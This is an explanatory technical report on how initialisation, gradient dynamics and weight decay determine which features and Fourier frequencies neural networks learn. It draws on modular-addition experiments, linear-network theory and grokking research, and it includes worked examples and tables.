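# How training selects a neural network's internal representations: starting weights, gradients and weight decay

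## The task, the networks and the ways in which solutions can differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. Two such settings may carry out the same calculation with different numbers, or they may carry out different calculations. This report examines how the starting weights, gradients and weight decay affect which setting training reaches.

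*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) starts with a question about a clock: if it is 9 o'clock, what time will it be in 5 hours? One person might count up hour by hour, another might add 9 and 5 and subtract 12, a third might remember the answer, and a fourth might picture the hour hand turning. All of them would answer 2 o'clock, so the answer alone does not show which method a person used. A trained network's answers don't show its method either, but we can inspect its representation, which is the pattern of activity or weights by which it encodes its inputs, and its algorithm, which is the computation it performs on that representation to reach an answer.

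### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is the best-studied test case. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, usually a prime. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. All the possible inputs form a table of p² pairs (49 for p = 7 and 3,481 for p = 59), and experimenters typically train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

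In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) proposed using such tables to study how networks generalise. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 4 as the successor of 3, so any order among the numbers inside the trained network has to come from training. The task is also useful because researchers can use mathematics to draw up a short list of candidate features in advance, which is almost never possible with images or text.

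The usual networks are small and have three parts. An embedding gives each integer its own list of numbers. A hidden layer of neurons follows; each neuron takes a weighted sum of the two embeddings and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. The output layer then turns the neurons' activity into p scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write a network with M neurons as

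$$f(a,b)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\,\sigma\big(\langle h_a+h_b,\theta_m\rangle\big).$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the embeddings of the two inputs, $\theta_m$ holds the input weights of neuron m, σ is the nonlinear function, and $\xi_m$ holds that neuron's p output weights. The embedding can be trainable or a fixed "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the integer's own place and zeros elsewhere. In the one-hot case, $\theta_m$ has one weight per integer. The training loss (cross-entropy) converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct answer.

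Researchers vary this design. The network in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) joins the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them, then passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. Results from one design may not hold for another.

### Numbers on a circle

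One geometric solution to the task places each integer t on a circle at the angle 2πkt/p, that is, at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the integers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an ordinary clock face is the case p = 12 and k = 1.

For example, when p = 7 and k = 2, consecutive integers are two sevenths of a full circle apart, or about 102.9 degrees. Adding 3 and 5 means adding their angles, 308.6 and 154.3 degrees. The sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing one full turn, which is the angle for 1. The answer is the candidate c with the largest score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

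| Integer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle on the circle | 0° | 102.9° | 205.7° | 308.6° | 51.4° | 154.3° | 257.1° |
| Score as the answer to 3 + 5 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

Going round this circle one meets the integers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Neighbours differ by 4 because 2 × 4 leaves remainder 1 after division by 7. The scrambled order does no harm, since the score reaches 1 only where a + b − c is a multiple of p. Edelman and colleagues state the general identity, for any k from 1 to p − 1:

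$$(a+b)\bmod p=\arg\max_{c}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct circles, which is 3 for p = 7 and 29 for p = 59. In exact arithmetic, any one of them solves the whole task. Using more circles can increase the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. In the table, the margin is 0.38. If a network averages the scores from all three frequencies, the waves mostly cancel at every wrong answer, leaving each with a score of −1/6, and the margin rises to about 1.17. A network can therefore benefit from using several circles, though the identity gives no reason to prefer one circle over another.

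Adding angles also involves products of the two inputs, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs, but a neuron that squares their sum does so indirectly, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. This is one reason theorists often replace the ReLU with a square.

### The strength of a frequency

A trained embedding has many more than two dimensions, and several circles can lie in it at once. A Fourier transform separates them. If $E_n$ is the embedding of integer n, with d coordinates, Ding and colleagues define the component at frequency k and its Fourier signal as

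$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,E_n,\qquad \|F_k\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}|F_{k,j}|^2 .$$

The coefficients are complex numbers, so the square is the squared modulus. For the circle in the table, the signal is p²/2 = 24.5 at k = 2 and zero at k = 1 and k = 3. In a random embedding whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance s², every frequency has the same expected signal, pds², and only chance makes some a little stronger than others. The initial signal is a frequency's signal before training starts. Applied to the input or output weights of a single neuron, the same transform gives a size and a phase (the position of the wave's peak) for each frequency.

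### How training moves the weights

Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$, where η is the step size. As the steps become infinitely small, this rule becomes a differential equation called gradient flow, $dw/dt=-\nabla L(w)$. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can sometimes solve it exactly. Real training takes finite steps and often estimates the slope from a sample of the data, so results about gradient flow only approximate it.

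A single equation shows how such a process selects a solution. Suppose a model has two weights that must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and its loss is half the squared error. Infinitely many pairs fit, including (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The gradient always points along the direction (1, 2), because moving along (2, −1) leaves the error unchanged. Gradient flow from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 2), the smallest solution. Gradient flow from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), because nothing in the loss removes the initial weights' component along (2, −1).

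This is a case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general version, that if gradient flow starts from zero on a solvable system of linear equations and reaches a solution, that solution is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. It also warns that implicit bias need not lead to the solution that does best on new data. In the example, which solution training reaches depends on the starting point. For deep networks, the starting scale, which is the overall size of the random weights before training, matters too, and *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) bases an explanation of delayed generalisation on the size of the weights.

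Weight decay steadily shrinks all weights during training, which adds an explicit preference for small weights to the implicit one. In the two-weight example, a small decay with coefficient λ = 0.01 hardly disturbs the fit, but it slowly erases the leftover part along (2, −1), so the solution drifts from near (3, 1) to near (1, 2). The fit forms about 500 times faster than the leftover part disappears. A model can therefore fit its training data early and keep changing long afterwards.

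With plain gradient descent there is only one kind of decay to discuss. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss adds λw to the gradient, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. Most of the experiments, however, use Adam, an optimiser that rescales every weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that it then matters where the decay enters. In coupled weight decay it joins the gradient before Adam rescales it:

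$$g_t=\nabla L(w_t)+\lambda w_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

In decoupled weight decay, the version known as AdamW, the averages contain the loss gradient alone and the shrinking happens separately:

$$g_t=\nabla L(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for averages that start at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

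If two weights are the same size but one has typical gradients of 1 and the other 0.01, decoupled decay shrinks both at the same rate. Coupled decay divides the shrinking term by the gradient size, so it shrinks the second weight roughly a hundred times as fast. The figure is approximate because Adam's divisor changes during training and includes the decay term. Coupled decay therefore most strongly shrinks the weights that have little effect on the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of penalty coefficient makes the two rules equivalent for an optimiser that scales the updates to different weights unequally.

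The meaning of the decay coefficient λ also depends on the convention. The 2017 algorithm subtracts λw, whereas the software library PyTorch and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) subtract ηλw, where η is the step size. Under PyTorch's convention, a step size of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1 multiply a weight by 0.999 at each step, which halves it in about 700 steps if nothing else changes it.

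### Grokking

Interest in modular arithmetic grew out of an experiment in which Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The transformer fitted the training pairs almost perfectly in fewer than a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half. They gave the name "grokking" to this rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

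How long the delay must be to count as grokking is a matter of convention. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, count a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95 per cent at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent. Zhao uses the ratio of the two times. By either measure, grokking describes when a network generalises, and a network can settle on a representation without grokking. For example, most of the experiments by He and colleagues use the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs on which accuracy could lag.

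### Where two trained networks can differ

Two networks that answer every training pair correctly may still give different answers on unseen inputs. One may have stored only the training pairs, while the other applies the rule. This difference may not show up in the training loss.

If both networks also answer the unseen pairs correctly, their algorithms may still differ, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms that Zhong and colleagues distinguish. Two networks with the same algorithm can also rely on different features. For example, with p = 7, one might place the integers on the circle of frequency 2 while another uses frequencies 1 and 3. It is more useful to reserve the word "algorithm" for the kind of computation, although some authors might say that networks with different frequencies use different algorithms. The distinction is useful because what selects a frequency may have nothing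 to do with what selects a computation.

Even when the frequencies are fixed, the computation may use a few neurons or nearly all of them. Sager and colleagues make this distinction between the algorithm and the circuit, their term for how neurons implement the algorithm.

Finally, two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have different internal geometry. For example, dividing a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and multiplying its output weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the neuron has one input weight and one output weight, both initially 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to about 100. Weight decay therefore penalizes the rescaled version much more, although the loss is the same for both.

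The ten cases fall under these levels as follows. Two of them span more than one.

| What differs | Cases that concern it |
|---|---|
| Answers on unseen inputs | Memorising the training pairs or learning the rule; the size of the starting weights, which also affects whether the features are relearned (rich training) or barely move (lazy training) |
| Algorithm | How much the learned algorithm varies between networks; strategies that compete in larger models |
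| Features | Two features in a linear network; which frequencies survive in modular addition; how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron; how many frequencies the weight penalty favours; features that compete in larger models |
| Number of neurons | How many neurons carry the solution |
| Internal geometry, with the function unchanged | Networks that compute the same function with different representations |

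## Two features competing in a linear network

In the two-weight example, which had a single layer, training did not change the part of the starting weights that had no effect on the loss. Adding a second layer changes how training moves the weights, even in a linear network, whose neurons add up their weighted inputs without applying a nonlinear function. A two-layer linear network can only compute functions that a single layer could also compute, but its output depends on products of weights. The gradient on each weight is therefore proportional to the weight it multiplies, so a feature that starts with small weights also starts with small gradients. As a result, one feature can fit the target before another has grown much.

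### How one mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved gradient flow for a linear network with one hidden layer. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the relation between inputs and targets into separate modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s (a singular value) measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. From suitable starting weights the modes do not affect each other, and two numbers describe each one: the weight a from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and the weight b from there to the output pattern. The mode's loss is ½(s − ab)², so gradient flow gives

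$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Let u = ab be the mode's contribution to the output. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The difference a² − b² never changes during training, and it is tiny if both weights start tiny, so Saxe and colleagues set a = b. Then a² + b² = 2u and

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and as it approaches s the growth stops. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time that the mode takes to grow from $u_0$ to $u_f$:

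$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)}.$$

For half strength, $u_f=s/2$, this becomes ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). A mode that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength after 3.5 time units if s = 1 and after 6.2 if s = 0.5, so the network learns stronger modes first. The starting size has less influence because only its logarithm enters the formula. With s = 1, reducing the starting size from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the time. The mode with s = 0.5 would have to start about 15 times as large as the one with s = 1 to reach half strength at the same time.

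The equal weights and separate modes are simplifying assumptions, but Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights. They trained these networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated how the modes grew well. A network with a smooth nonlinear function (tanh) behaved similarly on this task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

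The network learns some modes before others, but given enough time it learns them all, unless it has fewer hidden neurons than modes. In that case, the only stable end point contains the N strongest modes, where N is the number of hidden neurons.

### The threshold that weight decay sets

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), which contributes −λa and −λb to the two equations. The growth equation becomes

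$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-\lambda-u).$$

With weight decay λ, a mode whose strength s is greater than λ settles at s − λ instead of s, and a weaker mode shrinks to zero. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked out this threshold for networks with many inputs and outputs and described each mode's disappearance as a phase transition. Their running example has three modes, with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. A decay of 0.4 would leave the first two at 0.55 and 0.15 and remove the third. If a mode's strength equals λ, the equation reduces to du/dt = −2u², so the mode shrinks in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than weaker modes, which shrink exponentially. The exact results require the input correlations and the input-target correlations to share the same directions, though earlier simulations without that condition showed the same pattern.

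The threshold comes from the second layer. With one layer and one weight w, the same penalty gives w = s/(1 + λ), which shrinks every mode by the same proportion and removes none. This is ridge regression, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that gradient flow with weight decay on a linear model converges to it. With two layers, many pairs (a, b) give the same product u. The penalty is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals λ|u|. A penalty on the squares of the weights therefore acts as a penalty on the absolute size of their product. A squared penalty on u would flatten near zero, but λ|u| keeps its slope, so it can hold a weak mode at exactly zero. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) gives the matrix version, in which weight decay on two linear layers equals a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product.

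Weight decay also justifies the assumption of equal layers, because it makes a² − b² shrink exponentially at the rate 2λ. Layers that start unequal therefore become balanced if training lasts long enough.

### Two features and one target

So far, each mode has had its own part of the target. Often several features can explain the same part, and researchers sometimes call the resulting competition a neural race. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes pathways through a network that race to explain the variance in the data. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

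Let the output be c₁u₁ + c₂u₂. Each feature's size is again a product of two equal weights, and its gain c says how much output one unit of the feature produces. The target is 1, the remaining error is r = 1 − c₁u₁ − c₂u₂, and the loss is ½r². The same steps as before lead to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=2u_i\,(c_i\,r-\lambda),\qquad i=1,2.$$

The features influence each other only through r. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory of two-layer networks with small starting weights on the same fact. In this theory, a neuron stays dormant until its accumulated correlation with the remaining error reaches a threshold that depends on the logarithm of the neuron's starting size. Early growth therefore depends on both initial signal and gradient strength.

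Suppose feature 1 has the higher gain, c₁ = 1 against c₂ = 0.9, but feature 2 starts ten times as large, at 0.01 against 0.001. Without weight decay, the output reaches 99 per cent of the target after about five time units. By then feature 2 has a size of 0.94 and supplies 84 per cent of the output, while feature 1 has a size of 0.155 and supplies the other 16 per cent. Subtracting the two growth rates shows why training then stops changing the split:

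$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{u_1}{u_2}=2\,(c_1-c_2)\,r .$$

Feature 1 gains on feature 2 only until the error r reaches zero, after which the ratio between them stays fixed. In this run, the error summed over all of training is 2.5, which reduces feature 2's lead from a factor of 10 to a factor of 6. A feature that fits the target early can therefore deprive a better one of its gradient, an effect known as gradient starvation.

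The decay coefficient λ does not appear in the equation for the ratio, because decay shrinks both features at the same proportional rate. Decay affects the ratio indirectly, by keeping the error from reaching zero. With λ = 0.01, the output settles about 1 per cent below the target, and the small remaining error keeps shifting the ratio in favour of feature 1.

| Time | Feature 2's share of the output, no decay | Feature 2's share, λ = 0.01 | Remaining error, λ = 0.01 |
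|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.990 |
| 10 | 84% | 84% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 39% | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 84% | 8% | 0.010 |
| 3,000 | 84% | 1% | 0.010 |

The two features contribute equally after about 790 time units, and feature 1 supplies nine tenths of the output after about 1,860. The loss hardly changes during this time. The takeover is about ten times slower if either λ or the difference between the gains is ten times smaller. λ has this effect because the remaining error is proportional to it.

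The final state does not depend on the head start. If only feature 2 were present, the remaining error would be λ/c₂, or about 0.0111, and feature 1 would grow because that is above its threshold of λ/c₁ = 0.01. If only feature 1 is present, the error is 0.01, which is too small for feature 2 to grow. Producing one unit of output takes a size of 1 from feature 1 or 1.11 from feature 2, so the weight penalty is lower with feature 1. Later work on memorisation calls this comparison circuit efficiency. The exception is a feature that starts at exactly zero, which never grows, however useful it would be, because its growth rate is also zero.

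If the gains are equal, the right-hand side of the ratio equation is always zero, with or without decay, so feature 2 keeps its tenfold lead permanently. Every split of the output between the two features gives the same loss and the same penalty. The effect of a difference in starting size can therefore be temporary or permanent, depending on whether the features differ in gain and whether decay is present.

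### A third layer

This result is special to two layers. For a network with L layers of weights, all starting equal, Saxe and colleagues derived

$$\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so how fast a feature grows does not depend on its size. With two layers, the exponent is 1, so features grow exponentially and the ratio between two equally useful features stays the same. With three layers, it is 4/3, so the larger of two equally useful features grows faster even relative to its size. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares this effect to momentum because it slows the growth of small singular values and speeds up the growth of large ones.

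The same two starting sizes, 0.001 and 0.01, show how much depth matters when the gains are both 1 and there is no decay:

| Layers of weights | What stays constant during training | Smaller feature's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the difference u₂ − u₁ | 49.6% |
| 2 | the ratio u₂/u₁ | 9.1% |
| 3 | the difference of 1/∛u₁ and 1/∛u₂ | 0.4% |

With three layers, the tenfold lead grows to about 256-fold. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports the same tendency in experiments on filling in a matrix's missing entries. As depth rose from one to three, small singular values moved more slowly and large ones faster, and the solutions had effectively fewer directions.

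Depth also changes what weight decay can correct. In a three-layer version of the example with gains 1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.01, feature 2 again fits the target first. Feature 1 can grow afterwards only if its weight in each layer, multiplied by the remaining error of about 0.011, exceeds λ. That requires a weight of about 0.93, but feature 1's weight is about 0.17. Feature 1 therefore shrinks to zero despite its larger gain, and the network keeps feature 2, which had the head start.

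Ladewig and colleagues found that this trap is general. In linear networks with more than one hidden layer, zero is a local minimum for every mode at any positive decay, and gradient flow without noise cannot leave it. Modes also vanish abruptly as decay increases. With three layers of weights and s = 1, their formulas give a nonzero minimum only if λ is below about 0.47, and its total loss is lower than at zero only if λ is below about 0.40. As λ rises to 0.47, the mode drops from a quarter of its full strength to nothing, whereas in a two-layer network it would fade smoothly as λ approached 1. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) describes how the underlying penalty on the product of the layers gets steeper without limit as a singular value approaches zero.

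### What the model leaves out

The most important omission may be the optimiser, because most of the modular-addition experiments use Adam or AdamW. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses sign descent as a proxy for Adam. In sign descent, every weight moves at the same speed, and the gradient determines only the direction.

Under sign descent, both features' weights in the two-layer example grow at the same speed whatever their size or gain. The head start therefore matters much less, and without decay feature 2 ends with 52 per cent of the output instead of 84. Decoupled decay then slowly evens out the weights of the two features and leaves both in use. Coupled decay is added to the gradient before the sign is taken, so feature 2's weights shrink at full speed as soon as the error falls below λ/c₂, and feature 1 takes over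 within about one further time unit. The takeover after two thousand units is therefore specific to plain gradient flow. A more general analysis by Jacobs and colleagues reaches the compatible conclusion that, under sign descent, decoupled decay needs a deeper network to produce solutions that use few features. Adam lies somewhere between sign descent and gradient flow, because its running averages smooth the steps near a minimum.

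This analysis also leaves out noise. Training on random samples of the data, or on labels with random errors, keeps disturbing the weights after the network has fitted its data. In models built from products of weights, noise and weight decay both act like a penalty on absolute size, according to *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025). Noise might therefore drive a slow takeover even without decay. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) predicts that with noisy labels, Adam recovers a target made of few features more efficiently than stochastic gradient descent does. The behavior of sign descent without noise or decay does not suggest this advantage.

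Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to hold for some nonlinear networks early in training, while small weights keep the neurons in their nearly linear range, and to become less accurate later. The assumption of balanced layers is also less safe in nonlinear networks. *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starts, whereas in nonlinear networks an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. The theory has gaps even for linear networks. A survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), lists as unproved the exact conditions near zero under which training learns modes one after another, from strongest to weakest.

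### When a sparse solution needs weight decay

The two-feature model is a small case of a reparameterised model, in which each coefficient is a product of K trainable factors. Weight decay on the factors acts as a penalty on each coefficient's absolute value raised to the power 2/K. When K = 2, the penalty is on the absolute value itself. Larger values of K more strongly favour sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, as when feature 1 supplies the whole output and feature 2 nothing.

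Training can also reach sparse solutions without decay if the weights start small enough. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights, minimise a modified sum of absolute values as the starting weights approach zero. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis of almost sparse solutions from gradient flow to finite steps and random samples. But the starting weights may have to be extremely small. In the two-feature example without decay, even if both features started at the same size, that size would have to be below about one billionth for feature 1 to end with 90 per cent of the output.

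*Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that explicit decay can be necessary when the starting weights are large. As in the two-weight example, only decay removes the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is minimized when all coefficients are zero, that the loss moves the weights only within a fixed lower-dimensional subspace, and that every coefficient starts large. Without decay, at least as many coefficients remain nonzero as there are dimensions outside that subspace.

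The theorem covers leftovers that have no effect on the loss. It does not apply to the two-feature example, where both features reduce the error and decay selects between two working solutions, though the equations lead to the same conclusion about decay. Xu and colleagues also tested their own training method, which combines factors, decay and an adaptive step size, on a linear problem with 10,000 coefficients, only one of them nonzero. Stronger decay tended to give sparser solutions, while the test loss stayed close to the best achievable. They acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify in deep networks, and that sparsity reduces performance somewhat when the minimum does not lie at zero. In the two-feature example, that reduction is the permanent error λ/c₁, or 1 per cent of the target.

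## Which frequencies survive in modular addition

In the two-feature example, we could calculate in advance which feature would supply the output. A network that learns addition modulo 59 has 29 candidate circles, and nobody can solve its equations exactly. Ding and colleagues therefore trained one small network many times and tallied which circles remained at the end, to find out how far the starting weights determine the result.

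Their network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and gives each integer an embedding of 128 numbers. They drew every starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They trained the network for 30,000 steps on a random 80 per cent of the pairs, using AdamW with a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5. They chose this strong decay so that the network would generalise quickly.

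By the end of training, usually three to five of the 29 frequencies still have a large signal, and Ding and colleagues call these the survivors. The signals of the others fall almost to zero. During training, the embedded integers settle onto a clean circle in the plane of each surviving frequency and collapse towards the centre in the planes of the others.

In work presented at a 2024 ICML workshop, Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. They propose measuring a frequency's fitness by its signal before training and by how fast that signal changes in the first few steps.

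### Initial signal

The initial signals differ little. In a random embedding of this size, the average signal is 59 × 128 = 7,552, with a standard deviation of about 9 per cent of that. The strongest of the 29 frequencies typically starts about 20 per cent above the average.

To test whether such a small head start matters, Ding and colleagues kept one embedding fixed and trained the network 50 times, each time with new random weights in the other layers and a new split of the data. A frequency's survival rate is the share of these runs in which it survived. They repeated this for ten embeddings and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate.

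Initial signal accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in survival rates (the square of the correlation). It predicts a single run less well, because a rate over 50 runs averages out the effects of the other layers and the data split. Ding and colleagues used survival rates because they found that frequencies with a strong initial signal do not always survive.

They then took a starting embedding, applied the Fourier transform, enlarged or shrank one frequency, transformed the result back and trained the network from there. A frequency that started far above the rest survived in nearly every run, and one that started far below the rest rarely did. This is better evidence than the correlation because the experimenters chose which frequency to change.

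In a third experiment, they gave two frequencies in the starting embedding signals of s and r × s, with r between 0 and 1, and gave all the others a signal of one millionth. The stronger frequency always survived, and the second survived more often as r increased. Some of the frequencies that started near zero also grew back and survived, even though the first two had started much stronger.

Ding and colleagues do not explain why the frequency returns, and its return fits poorly with the comparison to species. A possible reason is that only the embedding lacks the frequency. The hidden layers still have ordinary random weights, so the loss gradient can push the frequency back into the embedding. In the two-feature linear model, by contrast, a feature that started near zero grew slowly because all of its weights were tiny. Adam also rescales small gradients, so a weight can go from 0 to about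 1 in a hundred steps at a step size of 0.01.

The shape of the initial embedding seems to matter less than its strength. Ding and colleagues measured shape with a score called circularity, which reaches 1 when the embedding's projection at a given frequency forms a perfect circle. They found inconclusive evidence that frequencies with high initial circularity survive more often, as they would if training simply kept the best circles that arose by chance at initialization.

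### Initial gradient

The second measure, which Ding and colleagues call the initial gradient, is the change in a frequency's signal over one of the first few training steps, so it includes the effect of weight decay as well as that of the loss. Under PyTorch's convention, weight decay at their settings multiplies every weight by 0.995 at each step, which alone removes about 1 per cent of each signal, or about 75 units from an average one. All the signals shrank at first, but those of the frequencies that eventually survived tended to shrink less.

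Decay alone cannot produce this pattern. Decay takes the largest amount from the strongest signals, so if it acted alone, the weakest frequencies would decline most slowly, and frequencies with higher measured gradients would be less likely to survive. Ding and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that the loss already favours some frequencies within the first four steps.

Frequencies with both a high initial signal and a high initial gradient were the most likely to survive. A linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a straight line, used these two numbers to classify frequencies as survivors or non-survivors with 83.8 per cent accuracy.

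If three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency dies is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless its data contained the two groups in more equal numbers, and Ding and colleagues do not report the proportions. The rise in survival rate with the gradient is more informative, but it is only a correlation, because they never changed the gradient while holding the signal fixed.

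### What weight decay removes

Without weight decay, all 29 frequencies survive and the network fails to generalise. As weight decay increases, fewer frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues interpret weight decay as the resource limit that forces the frequencies to compete.

At zero decay, though, a frequency can survive even if the network doesn't use it, as in the two-weight example. The embedding starts with a sizeable random signal at every frequency, and nothing steadily erases it. The count at zero decay therefore doesn't show that the network has learned 29 circles.

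With a decay of 0.5, a signal that the loss does not push back up shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000 in the first 1,000 steps. As in the two-feature example, which frequencies survive depends on which ones the loss pushes back up, not on decay alone.

Ding and colleagues also measured the loss gradient on the embedding separately, by taking its Fourier transform. The gradient peaked at about step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. They conclude that weight decay then becomes the main influence on the signals.

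Weight decay alone plausibly explains why the dead frequencies vanish, but not why the survivors stay strong until step 30,000. If only decay were acting on the survivors, they would vanish as quickly as the others, so something must be replacing what decay removes. Adam's rescaling lets even a tiny loss gradient do this, which can keep a circle in place for the rest of training. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam's upward push balances a decay of 0.5 when the weight reaches about 2, however small the gradient is.

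Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also treat weight decay as a filter in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, their theory of a two-layer network that starts from small weights. In their approximation, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently at first, each at a rate that depends on the product of its weights in different parts of the network. A frequency survives decay only if its starting weights are large enough and well enough matched for it to grow fast. Similarly, in the three-layer linear network, weight decay could permanently eliminate a useful feature that had started too small.

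Wang and colleagues tested four values of weight decay, λ, on a training set in which a tenth of the labels were random. Without decay, the network memorised everything, including the wrong labels, and scored zero on unseen pairs. With λ = 0.0001 it learned both the rule and the wrong labels, and with λ = 0.0005 it kept the rule and forgot the wrong labels. With λ = 0.001, training did not converge. During training, most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few grew, each concentrating on one frequency. These results support the idea of a threshold, although whole neurons disappeared here, rather than frequencies in a shared embedding.

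### Training with only a few frequencies

In exact arithmetic, one circle is enough to solve the task, but the network almost always keeps at least three. Ding and colleagues tried to force it to use fewer. They trained the network normally and noted which two frequencies had the largest signals at the end. They then went back to the starting embedding, set every frequency to zero except the ones they wanted to keep, and trained again.

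| Frequencies kept in the starting embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest survivor of the first run | Test loss spikes repeatedly, other frequencies revive, and the network ends with four circles |
| The two strongest survivors | Test loss falls to about 0.0000001, sooner than with all frequencies, and the network uses only these two circles |
| One frequency chosen at random | The network struggles to learn, and at least three circles survive |
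| Two frequencies chosen at random | The network struggles to learn, and at least three circles survive |

No network in their experiments settled on a single circle. With p = 59, one circle gives a margin of only about 0.006 before scaling, so the network would need very large weights to give confident answers.

Ding and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which they isolated one, two or three circles and followed the test loss over 30,000 steps. Two circles still left a considerable loss, and it took three to bring it close to zero. But the table shows that two can be enough if the network starts with the right two. They therefore suspect that training tends to produce more circles than the network needs.

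The paper calls the two successful frequencies the fittest, but they were picked by their signals after training. This makes the comparison partly circular, since those frequencies had already done well from the same starting embedding. Still, random pairs did much worse, which shows that the choice is not arbitrary. Testing whether initial signal is the reason would require keeping the two frequencies whose signals were largest before any training.

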